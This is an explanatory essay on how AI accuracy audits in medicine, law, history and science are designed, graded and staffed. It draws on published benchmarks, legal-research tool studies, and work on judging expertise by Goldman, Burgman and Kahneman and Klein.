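# Who is qualified to audit an AI system's accuracy in medicine, law, history and science

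## What an accuracy audit is and where human judgement enters

An accuracy audit checks how often an AI system's answers in medicine, law, history or a science are correct. The auditors follow a set procedure to test a claim that someone else has made about the system, usually a developer or vendor but sometimes researchers. Accountancy and food safety have long used audits, and much of their vocabulary carries over. But while an accountant can compare a ledger with a bank statement, only someone who knows the subject can decide whether an answer about a drug interaction or a medieval charter is right, so the audit's worth depends heavily on who does the checking.

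Evaluations disagree about whether OpenEvidence, a company whose free search engine answers doctors' questions from medical journals, has a more accurate tool than its rivals. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company's Darwin model outperformed some of its top competitors with a perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method) made up of medical exam questions. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported that general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than OpenEvidence, and the company called for a retraction (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians rated OpenEvidence above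 models from the same three companies on every measure.

A reader without medical training who wants to know which result to believe has to find out what "accurately" meant in each study, where the questions came from, who judged the answers, and whether the judges were competent and had nothing to gain.

### The parts of epistemic reliability

Epistemic reliability is how far people can rely on a system's statements. It covers how often they are true, whether the cited sources support them, and whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. An answer can meet one of these criteria and fail another. It may be correct but cite an irrelevant source, or it may faithfully reproduce a source that is out of date.

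Some audits score the parts separately. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' hospital discharge summaries, has one set of questions on clinical content and another on the evidence for it. On the content questions, an answer scores 0 if it invents a diagnosis or medication, and 1 if its core is correct "per the notes" but it leaves out a detail the question asked for. Because answers are judged against the notes, one that repeats a doctor's mistake in them would count as correct.

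Feng and colleagues also asked about accuracy, source quality and verifiability separately, and OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality. But in the main analysis, the physicians saw the text of each answer without its citations. They could judge the sources only by what the text mentioned, not by checking whether a cited article supported a sentence. The results were similar among a smaller group who saw the citations.

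Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Two cases show the arithmetic:

- 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 90 are correct: well calibrated.
- 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 70 are correct: overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A system can be well calibrated but often wrong, if it attaches 60% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. A doctor may still prefer it to a more accurate system that sounds equally sure of everything, because the doctor can use the calibrated system's stated confidence to decide when to look something up. In *First, do NOHARM*, a test of the harm that AI medical advice could do, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, yet developers expect physicians to take responsibility for every output. Calibration is not among the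 five dimensions in the study by Feng and colleagues or the four on which the NYU physicians judged answers (correctness, clarity, completeness and safety), so a badly calibrated system could come first in either study.

### From claim to verdict

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any AI audit into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. An accuracy audit needs less access than most. An auditor of a company's safety practices may have to interview staff and read internal records, but an accuracy auditor can usually work by putting questions to the system and reading its answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access. An accuracy audit is difficult because of the judgements the auditor has to make along the way.

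Somebody first has to **state the claim** in a form that evidence could refute. A claim that a system is "more accurate" must specify the rivals, the questions and the measure. Feng and colleagues chose the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, and they fixed it before analysing the data. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 30.8. That is a clear lead, but it doesn't show how many of OpenEvidence's answers were right, since a tool can beat its rivals and still be wrong often. A vendor's marketing staff, or an auditor who accepts the vendor's wording, could easily turn a claim about beating rivals into a claim about being right. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics.

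**Drawing the sample** requires a judgement about which questions are typical. Feng and colleagues started from more than seven million queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They removed follow-up questions and requests for translation or paperwork, then sampled 100 questions in each of 36 specialties. They say the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Each study therefore drew its questions from users of one of the tools it compared, and that tool's side won. Feng and colleagues concede that doctors may take particular kinds of question to a specialised tool, though OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. A statistician can draw a random sample from an unsuitable pool without noticing. In Kenya, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians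 using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, randomly selected 507 cases from 5,107 of local origin so that the test would resemble local clinics.

**Obtaining the answers** is where a domain specialist (a person trained and practising in the field, such as a cardiologist or tax lawyer) is most likely to miss something. A machine-learning specialist, trained in building and testing AI systems, would ask which version answered, whether it could search the web, and what instructions came with the question. Feng and colleagues sent their questions through each company's programming interface, with web search on for the general models. For OpenEvidence they could record only a date, because the company gave no version number. Wu and colleagues also had people test some products by hand, on about a tenth of their benchmark. Wherever both kinds of score existed, the hand-tested one was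 lower. The testing dates also differed, so the cause is uncertain, but most doctors type into an app, so the lower scores may be closer to what they get.

Next the auditors **fix a standard** for grading. This may be a reference answer, or answer key, which they will treat as correct, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria written in advance, each worth points. For NOHARM, 29 physicians helped to build rubrics covering 4,249 actions a doctor might take across 100 cases, with three expert ratings for each action. These standards become outdated as knowledge changes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, a 2026 paper on revised clinical guidelines, two clinicians judged 300 answers against the updated guidance. An auditor using a key based on the earlier guidelines would have marked some outdated answers correct. A specialist who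 relies on what they learned in training can make the same mistake. Instead of using a key, Feng and colleagues used comparative judgement, in which a grader picks the better of two answers. They argue that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good. Their method leaves that decision to each grader, who need not explain it.

**Grading** is the part of an audit most people picture. A grader is a person or AI model that judges individual answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, in random order and without knowing which systems had produced them. These are good precautions, but OpenEvidence had emailed 12,000 physicians to find those 149, and the median comparison, which covered two answers and five questions about them, took 127 seconds. Few graders can have looked much up in that time, so the ratings mostly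 reflect what a specialist believes on reading the answers. *DeepER-Med* (2026), a paper on a medical research tool, had the expert who contributed each question grade the answers to it. That expert probably knows the topic well but is also an author of the study, and the team had recast every rival's answer in a template based on its own tool's format.

To **combine the grades**, someone must decide how much weight to give each error. Wu and colleagues gave severe errors more weight than mild ones, and counted the omission of a needed action as an error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a scheme that penalised only false statements would have missed most of them. These choices are clinical and partly moral, but a statistician who makes them alone may treat them as purely technical. Graders also disagree, so auditors need a measure of inter-rater reliability (how consistently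 different graders judge the same answers) and a procedure for adjudication (settling a final verdict when graders differ).

The last step is to **report the result**, with its uncertainty and the date and conditions under which it holds. In July 2026, Lazarus wrote in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that Ask, an assistant from OpenEvidence's competitor Doximity, had ranked first in NOHARM. But Wu and colleagues detected no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools they tested, so a reader who saw only the ranking would conclude more than the data support.

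OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score on another ground, arguing that a sound method would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. Wu and colleagues had checked for memorisation by comparing scores on published and private cases, and found no sign of it in any system they tested. That comparison would detect a system that had learned the published cases, but not one that had retained the private cases from an earlier round. The latter seems to be Nadler's worry, though Lazarus reports no evidence that it happened.

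Hardly anyone has all the skills an audit requires. The panel is everyone responsible for the audit: the graders, the methodologists who design the sample and the analysis, the adjudicators and a chair.

### Who the auditors are

Standards bodies classify auditors by their relation to what they check. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page from the European Union Agency for Railways, defines a first-party audit as one conducted by an organisation itself or on its behalf. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, describes an assessor with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or potential customer. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) describes an assessor independent of both the provider and users' interests. By these definitions, a hospital that tests a tool before buying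 it is a second party, and an eminent cardiologist whom a laboratory pays to grade its model is doing first-party work.

Writers on AI use "third-party" and "external" more loosely. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) reserves "third-party" for researchers who act without the company's knowledge or approval, and calls hired outside firms "external". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party while others would deny that such a person is external at all. It sensibly advises looking at the actual arrangements rather than the label. No single label describes the study by Feng and colleagues well, for example. They have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which, but OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians.

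Several kinds of body now do this work:

- Laboratories and vendors pay specialists. Doximity, for instance, has physicians check its assistant's answers against the sources they cite.
- Academic groups such as those behind NOHARM and the Kenyan study write their own cases or draw them from clinical records, and recruit their own panels.
- Commercial evaluators sell audits to the companies they examine. Farley and Lansang describe a growing industry, and a weakness in it: an auditor who hopes for repeat business has reason to publish narrow and favourable findings. They also quote Cathy O'Neil, who founded one such firm, on why she most often fails to get a job. Lawyers fear that if she finds a problem the client cannot fix, the client can no longer deny knowing about it.
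- Public bodies do less on accuracy than one might expect. The British and American government institutes that test models before release, as Brundage and colleagues describe them, look for safety and security problems. Raji and colleagues found in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed devices that used AI.

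The people who most need an audit are usually unable to judge the auditors. A hospital administrator can read the disclosures in the two OpenEvidence studies and count the graders. Feng and colleagues list further differences. The NYU team used 12 physicians from one institution, who scored answers singly and with no known matching of specialty to question, while their own 149 came from 36 states and compared answers in pairs. The administrator would need another expert, in research methods, to judge whether those differences make the later study more believable. Peer review does not settle the matter either. The NYU study was peer-reviewed, but OpenEvidence rejects its result. The study that favours OpenEvidence is a preprint, and Nadler dismissed NOHARM partly because it was "not even peer-reviewed". The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the general problem of a novice who must choose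 between two experts.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for safety and security audits. This non-profit body could revoke auditors' accreditation, and would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A similar body for accuracy audits would need cardiologists to tell a good cardiology panel from a poor one.

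## How medicine, law, history and science decide what is correct

A grader needs a standard to mark an answer right or wrong. A tax lawyer can compare the answer with a statute, and a mathematician can compare it with a proof. A doctor may have a guideline, but mainly wants to know whether the patient would get better. These standards differ in how soon and how reliably anyone can apply them, so they also differ in who is qualified to grade.

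### Medicine

The best test of medical advice is what happens to the patients who follow it, but an auditor can rarely use that test. A drug that prevents heart attacks may take years to show its effect. Even then, one patient's recovery proves little, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on another treatment. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, that this also limits what doctors can learn about treatment from their own practice. They looked at 789 published evaluations of language models that touched on treatment, and 702 of them used a standard of correctness other than patients' outcomes, such as a guideline or an expert's opinion.

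HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that Feng and colleagues used as a second source of questions, relies on physicians' opinion. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Most of its 5,000 conversations are synthetic. Physicians listed the kinds of situation to include, and a language model wrote conversations to match. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches on Google. After OpenAI filtered out unrealistic conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each remaining one, for a total of 48,562 criteria.

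Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, includes a worked example of the scoring. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for dealing with her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It deducts 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for overcomplicating the explanation. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

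The answer in the example earns 22 out of 22. If it had also invented a clinical detail, it would have scored (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. An accurate answer that left out the safety monitoring would have scored 15/22, or 68%, only slightly more. Only about a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy, and more concern completeness, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a system's answers are right.

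Outsiders also have difficulty telling what a criterion is based on. Several physicians validated HealthBench's shared set of 34 criteria for critical behaviours, such as recognising an emergency. But in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria each applied to only one conversation. Physicians also often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *GAPS* (2025), a paper on a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians weighted its criteria without recording why one point mattered more than another. It also finds no formal link between the criteria and the ranking of medical evidence by strength. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya (2025) proposes basing HealthBench-style grading instead on clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations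 that professional societies and health agencies publish.

When an answer is graded against a dated guideline, other people can check the grade. Harris, Grayson and colleagues built a benchmark this way at the UK Health Security Agency, described in *Healthy LLMs?* (2025). They took current government guidance, had a language model write multiple-choice questions from individual passages, and dropped any question whose source the government had withdrawn. That left 8,090 questions from 687 documents, with each question traceable to a passage. Experts who reviewed a sample of 800 questions judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because an option marked wrong was as good as the one marked right.

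People with no public health training scored 88% using a search engine for up to about two minutes per question. So when the standard is a document, a careful lay reader can do much of the checking, because experts did the hard part when they wrote the guidance. But the standard varies by place. *ClinConsensus* (2026), for example, is a separate benchmark of 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice.

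Guidelines also have weaknesses as an answer key. Committees take years to write them and cannot foresee every combination of illnesses and drugs. Kaul and Khurshid cite the published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Diltiazem was causing the swelling, and furosemide treated it but lowered her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, it gave an answer labelled "guideline-directed" that recommended more furosemide. A grader who had only the heart-failure guideline could have marked that answer correct. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

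Drug labels make a worse answer key. Regulators use them to limit what manufacturers may advertise, and the labels leave out unapproved uses, which in some fields account for 30% to 80% of all medication use. Kaul and Khurshid gave Google's Gemini model the label for ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and asked it to check a proposed answer key. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the right answer for a patient whose pancreatitis the drug had resolved, because it had to treat the label as the truth. When Kaul and Khurshid also attached the published case report, Gemini chose correctly.

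Guidelines and doctors' judgement overlap, so an auditor does not have to choose between them. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of conversations started by medical professionals, and traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. But by the estimates they cite, doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in real practice. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts fall back on official documents when the task is abstract.

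If so, physicians who write rubrics are already using guidelines, often without naming them, and adding each guideline's title and date would take little work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) takes roughly this approach, recording where the evidence for every criterion came from and when the criterion applies. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two more settled disputes. A practising specialist is still needed to say when a guideline does not fit the patient.

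### Law

In law, an answer is correct if it matches the authority that binds courts in the relevant jurisdiction on the relevant date. A lawyer with a good database can often confirm this the same day, which is much faster than waiting for a patient's outcome and usually more certain. The lawyer cannot be certain where courts have not ruled on the question or disagree about it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI research tools meet this standard. The team, mostly from Stanford, put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, for comparison. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including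 some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on place or date, such as points on which federal appeal courts disagree. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The graders first decided whether an answer was correct. One false statement anywhere made it incorrect, while a true but partial answer counted as correct. For correct answers only, they then decided whether the cited authority supported the main points. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

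- If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, the answer is grounded.
- If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded.
- If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it was both correct and grounded. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

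By this measure, Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on just over 40% and Ask Practical Law AI on about 19%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, and the other two on slightly more than one in six. Ask Practical Law AI scored low on accuracy mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which put them at a disadvantage because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. The tests ran in spring 2024, so the figures describe old versions of these products.

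Many of the errors looked legally correct, so grading them required legal knowledge. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described a California ruling called *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, but the court in that case overturned *Arturo D.* Someone who checked only that each cited case existed would have marked the answer correct.

Three people did the first round of grading. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded a random sample of 48 answers and gave the same verdict on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. This agreement suggests the definitions were clear enough for a newcomer to apply, but the sample was small, and two graders can make the same mistake.

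Thomson Reuters replied in 2024 that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on the kinds of question its customers ask. Both figures could be right, since Magesh and colleagues designed some of their questions to expose known weaknesses. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and defended the claim by stressing that "linked" meant a user could click through to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that, by this definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and never hallucinate.

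Practising lawyers supplied the standard for *VLAIR* (October 2025), a report on legal research by Vals, a company that tests AI products. Firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions on US law, with reference answers and the sources that a good answer should cite. A separate group of lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two of them scored each answer, and a third checked any zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Lawyers at another American firm provided the human baseline. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

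The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. Part of that gap may come from the answer key. Vals thinks the lawyers lost marks for brevity, because a correct short answer could omit points in the firms' reference answers. On one question, about when the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profits, the lawyers scored 18% after leaving out most of the exceptions. A client might have wanted those exceptions or preferred the short answer.

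Part of the answer key also went out of date during the study. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, dated March 2025, was three, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. Vals collected the answers in July, when ChatGPT's answer of two states with laws in effect was correct, but a grader who applied the key literally would have marked it down. Another question named the wrong jurisdiction. The baseline lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error. Vals learned of it only at the end of the grading and dropped the question.

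The four products were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and at least one of their makers was a Vals customer. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears, so the report can't be used to confirm or correct the Stanford figures. Vendors could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis had withdrawn from every task in Vals's first report, in February 2025, except legal research, which Vals then moved to the October study. The vendors that had signed up for legal research declined to join the new study. Vals had used an AI grader in February because grading by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. It switched to human graders for legal research because, it said, correct answers vary too much.

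Some legal questions need no research because the answer is in a contract the grader can read. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), who work at the legal software company Robin AI and at Amazon, asked four lawyers how they review such answers. The lawyers split an answer into separate statements, check each one against the document, and then consider which statements are relevant and what is missing. A careful clerk could often check the statements, but it takes a lawyer to notice an important omission. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms correctly gave the 45-day deadline but omitted the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer paid late.

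### History

Historians argue from the evidence that has survived. For a question such as why a medieval town rebelled, that may be a few documents written by one side, and competent historians can interpret the same documents differently. Later events are unlikely to settle the question. Newly found evidence sometimes resolves a point, but no one can predict when it will be found.

An answer key can record the state of the evidence along with the fact. Seshat, a databank compiled by historians, archaeologists and research assistants, records whether past societies had particular features, such as a formal legal code. It uses one code for a feature that the evidence shows was present and another for a feature whose presence scholars only infer. It makes the same distinction for absent features and has a separate code for what is unknown.

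Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) turned part of Seshat into a benchmark called Hist-LLM, with about 36,000 data points on some 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Models had to choose between "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". The best of the seven models tested, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46% on a measure that weights each category equally, where guessing would score 25%. Newer models may well do better. A model that answers "present" when the key has "inferred present" is right about the past but overstates how well it is known. Historians care about that difference, but the four-way score gives such an answer no more credit than "absent". The key also reflects someone's judgement that the evidence supported an inference, and a later historian may disagree.

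Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, dealt with disagreement among scholars by asking narrower questions. Their benchmark, IslamicTurathBench, covers classical Islamic scholarship and has 3,465 questions from 35 works written over more than twelve centuries. Respected scholars in this tradition often give different, equally valid answers to a broad question, so many questions name a book, an author or a school. One asks whether, on the stronger view in the Shāfiʿī school of law, a woman may act as agent in the divorce of her husband's other wife. For 32 open-ended questions, the answer key lists several acceptable answers.

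The team then audited its own answer key by running AI models on a draft of the benchmark. They flagged questions on which leading models scored badly, two AI graders disagreed sharply, or the answer seemed not to match the passage supplied. Experts re-read the 462 flagged questions and corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole benchmark. They reworded 82 questions, revised 78 reference answers and changed which option counted as correct in 12 multiple-choice questions, with some questions needing more than one correction. About three in four of the flagged questions were sound, so a strong model's failure is only a weak sign that the key is wrong. But the experts did not re-read the other 3,003 questions in this audit, and a question might not have been flagged if the models made the same error as the key, so the true error rate could be higher than 3.2%.

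Even within Islamic studies, expertise is narrow. Three professors answered 148 of the questions without references and scored 75%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90%. Gaben and colleagues call the professors' score a generalist baseline, because the questions covered seven disciplines and each professor had to answer outside their own. To check the questions, the team assigned them to professors by field.

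Tying a question to a named text makes the grading firmer but limits what it covers. A scholar can establish with some confidence what Ibn Hishām's biography of the Prophet reports. A historian would then ask whether events happened as he reports them, and an answer key based on the text doesn't cover that. To grade an answer to that question, a historian has to know the rival interpretations and judge whether the answer presents them fairly. A historian committed to one interpretation may find that difficult.

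### Science

The sciences have some of the firmest standards of correctness and some that are quite unsettled. A mathematical proof is right if every step follows from the ones before. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can confirm this without relying on anyone's opinion. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement to check that it expresses the original claim.

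MedCalc-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the collection by Warner and colleagues, has 1,100 questions based on 55 clinical calculators, such as one for a baby's due date. A program can check whether the system's number is within a small margin of the reference answer, but a clinician has to judge whether the calculator was the right one for the patient.

An experimental finding is more secure when other laboratories have reproduced it, which can take years. Benchmark makers sometimes accept much weaker evidence for their answers. PubMedQA takes its questions from the titles of research papers and relies on each paper's own conclusion for the answer. A high score shows that a system can work out what a paper concluded, but not that the conclusion was true. Physicians who looked through PubMedQA for Warner and colleagues also found items that had no clinical relevance or were not even questions.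 Specialists have also disputed some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions with a more carefully prepared answer key.

Scientists sometimes disagree about a measurement. Physicists who trap neutrons and count the survivors find that a free neutron lasts about 878 seconds on average, while those who count decays in a beam of neutrons find about 888 seconds. The gap is much larger than the errors either group reports. A grader whose answer key had only one of these numbers would mark a system wrong for giving the other. A good answer mentions both, and a grader needs to know the field well enough to expect that.

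The table separates the firmer from the less settled questions in each field.

| Field and type of question | Standard of correctness | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: a guideline covers the case | The guideline in force at that place and date | A clinician in the specialty; a careful lay reader can check the answer against the text |
| Medicine: no guideline fits the patient | Outcomes in comparable patients, and clinical judgement where data are lacking | A practising specialist, with help from someone who can assess trial data |
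| Law: settled point | The statute or ruling that binds courts in that jurisdiction on that date | A lawyer or law librarian who works with that jurisdiction's law |
| Law: open point | How well the argument fits existing authority | Experienced lawyers in that area, who may reasonably differ |
| History: what a source reports | The text itself | A scholar who reads the language and knows the tradition |
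| History: what happened, and why | The balance of the surviving evidence | Several historians of the period, preferably with different views |
| Science: proof or calculation | Valid steps, or the right formula correctly applied | A computer, once a specialist has checked that the statement or formula fits the question |
| Science: experimental finding | Results that other groups have reproduced, with their margins of error | A researcher who knows the methods and the current disputes |

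## How to tell whether someone is an expert

Whoever assembles an audit panel needs practising specialists, and usually has to choose them without being one.

### What an outsider can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. This is different from having a reputation for expertise, which is mostly what the novice sees. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, distinguishes judging the disputed issue for oneself from judging the people who testify about it, and accepts that the former is very unpromising for someone without the training.

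Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging whether someone is an expert: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track record.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because many of the premises are specialist claims she can't check. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which Goldman counts as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor evidence of knowledge, since a well-coached witness has both.

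Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose each expert accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and a novice starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. One expert's endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to four to one, a probability of 80%. If a second expert has examined the matter independently, their endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the probability to 94%. But if the second expert just repeats the first one's view, they would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that the second endorsement also adds nothing if the second expert follows the first only some of the time, provided they are as likely to do so when the claim is false as when it is true. Five graders who trained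 under the same professor may therefore provide less evidence than five who reached their views independently.

Credentials have a similar weakness. A medical board certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts its members consider fundamental, so a certificate is a form of agreement with those members and won't reveal a mistake the whole field shares.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of cancer-drug studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This information is less useful when two rival experts both have something to gain, and a bias that a whole discipline shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

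Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check part of a record without another expert's help, because some claims that are beyond them today become easy to check later. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but anyone there can look up on the day. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some knowledge that the novice lacks. If that expert then trains or vouches for others, those people's credentials gain some support too. However, a novice can rarely get an expert's track record. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right, and hardly anyone records how often a cardiologist is right about other people's answers.

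Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of "expert": a person who knows the evidence in a field and how its leading researchers interpret it, but who may be wrong about the main questions. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a related distinction in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise have only learned to talk about it fluently, usually by spending years among practitioners. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, was himself an example of the second kind. When physicists compared his written answers to questions about the subject with those of a gravitational-wave physicist, they could not reliably tell which were his.

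An interview is a weak test of a grader's expertise, because a health journalist, or a legal academic who has never had a client, might pass it. Either could still be useful on a panel. The journalist, for example, may well notice that an answer misreports the current debate about a drug, but is less likely to notice that no hospital ward could deliver the recommended treatment.

### Credentials against performance

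*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the people whom experts regard most highly are also the most accurate. The 123 participants, who attended six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, came from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology and animal health, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. They described their background to the group, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their own field, giving a quantity or a probability for each. After seeing one another's estimates and, in most groups, discussing them, they answered again.

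The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 in the six groups, even though the members of some groups knew one another only from introductions of about a minute. People with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round, the correlation between a person's status and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47, where high-status people made smaller errors, to 0.12, where they made slightly larger ones. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test could have identified them.

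That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. In five of the six final correlations, higher status went with smaller errors, although one of the five was practically zero. With at most 25 people in a group and ten questions, the workshops could easily have missed a modest benefit. Estimating quantities is also a different task from grading answers. Still, anyone who picks the most eminent candidate is relying on an advantage that, if it exists, was too small to show up in these workshops. After discussion, a group's average estimate was usually as good as that of its most highly regarded member, and often much better.

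Credentials still have some value. Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that experts generally do better than lay people within their own field. It is reasonable to require a medical licence of people who apply to be graders, but their publication lists are a poor way to rank them.

### When experience produces skill

Experience helps much more in some occupations than in others. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were impressively good. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

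Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and they soon learn whether they were right. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't meet the conditions, because there is almost nothing reliable to learn. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his examinations spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

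They did not study radiologists, litigators or historians as such, but their conditions suggest where each should be trusted.

A radiologist works with fairly reliable cues, since tumours tend to look different from healthy tissue. A biopsy may show within days whether a suspicious shadow she reported is a tumour, but she may never hear about a tumour she missed if the patient turns up years later at another hospital. She therefore has a better chance of learning from her false alarms than from her misses, unless her department traces the misses and tells her about them.

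A litigator's expertise depends on the question. If he relies on an overruled case, he will soon learn of the mistake from a database or an opposing lawyer. If he predicts that a jury will believe a witness, he may wait years for a verdict, or never get one because the parties settle. Even a verdict doesn't show him which of many factors decided the case. An auditor can therefore reasonably trust his judgement of whether an authority is still good law more than his judgement of whether an argument would win.

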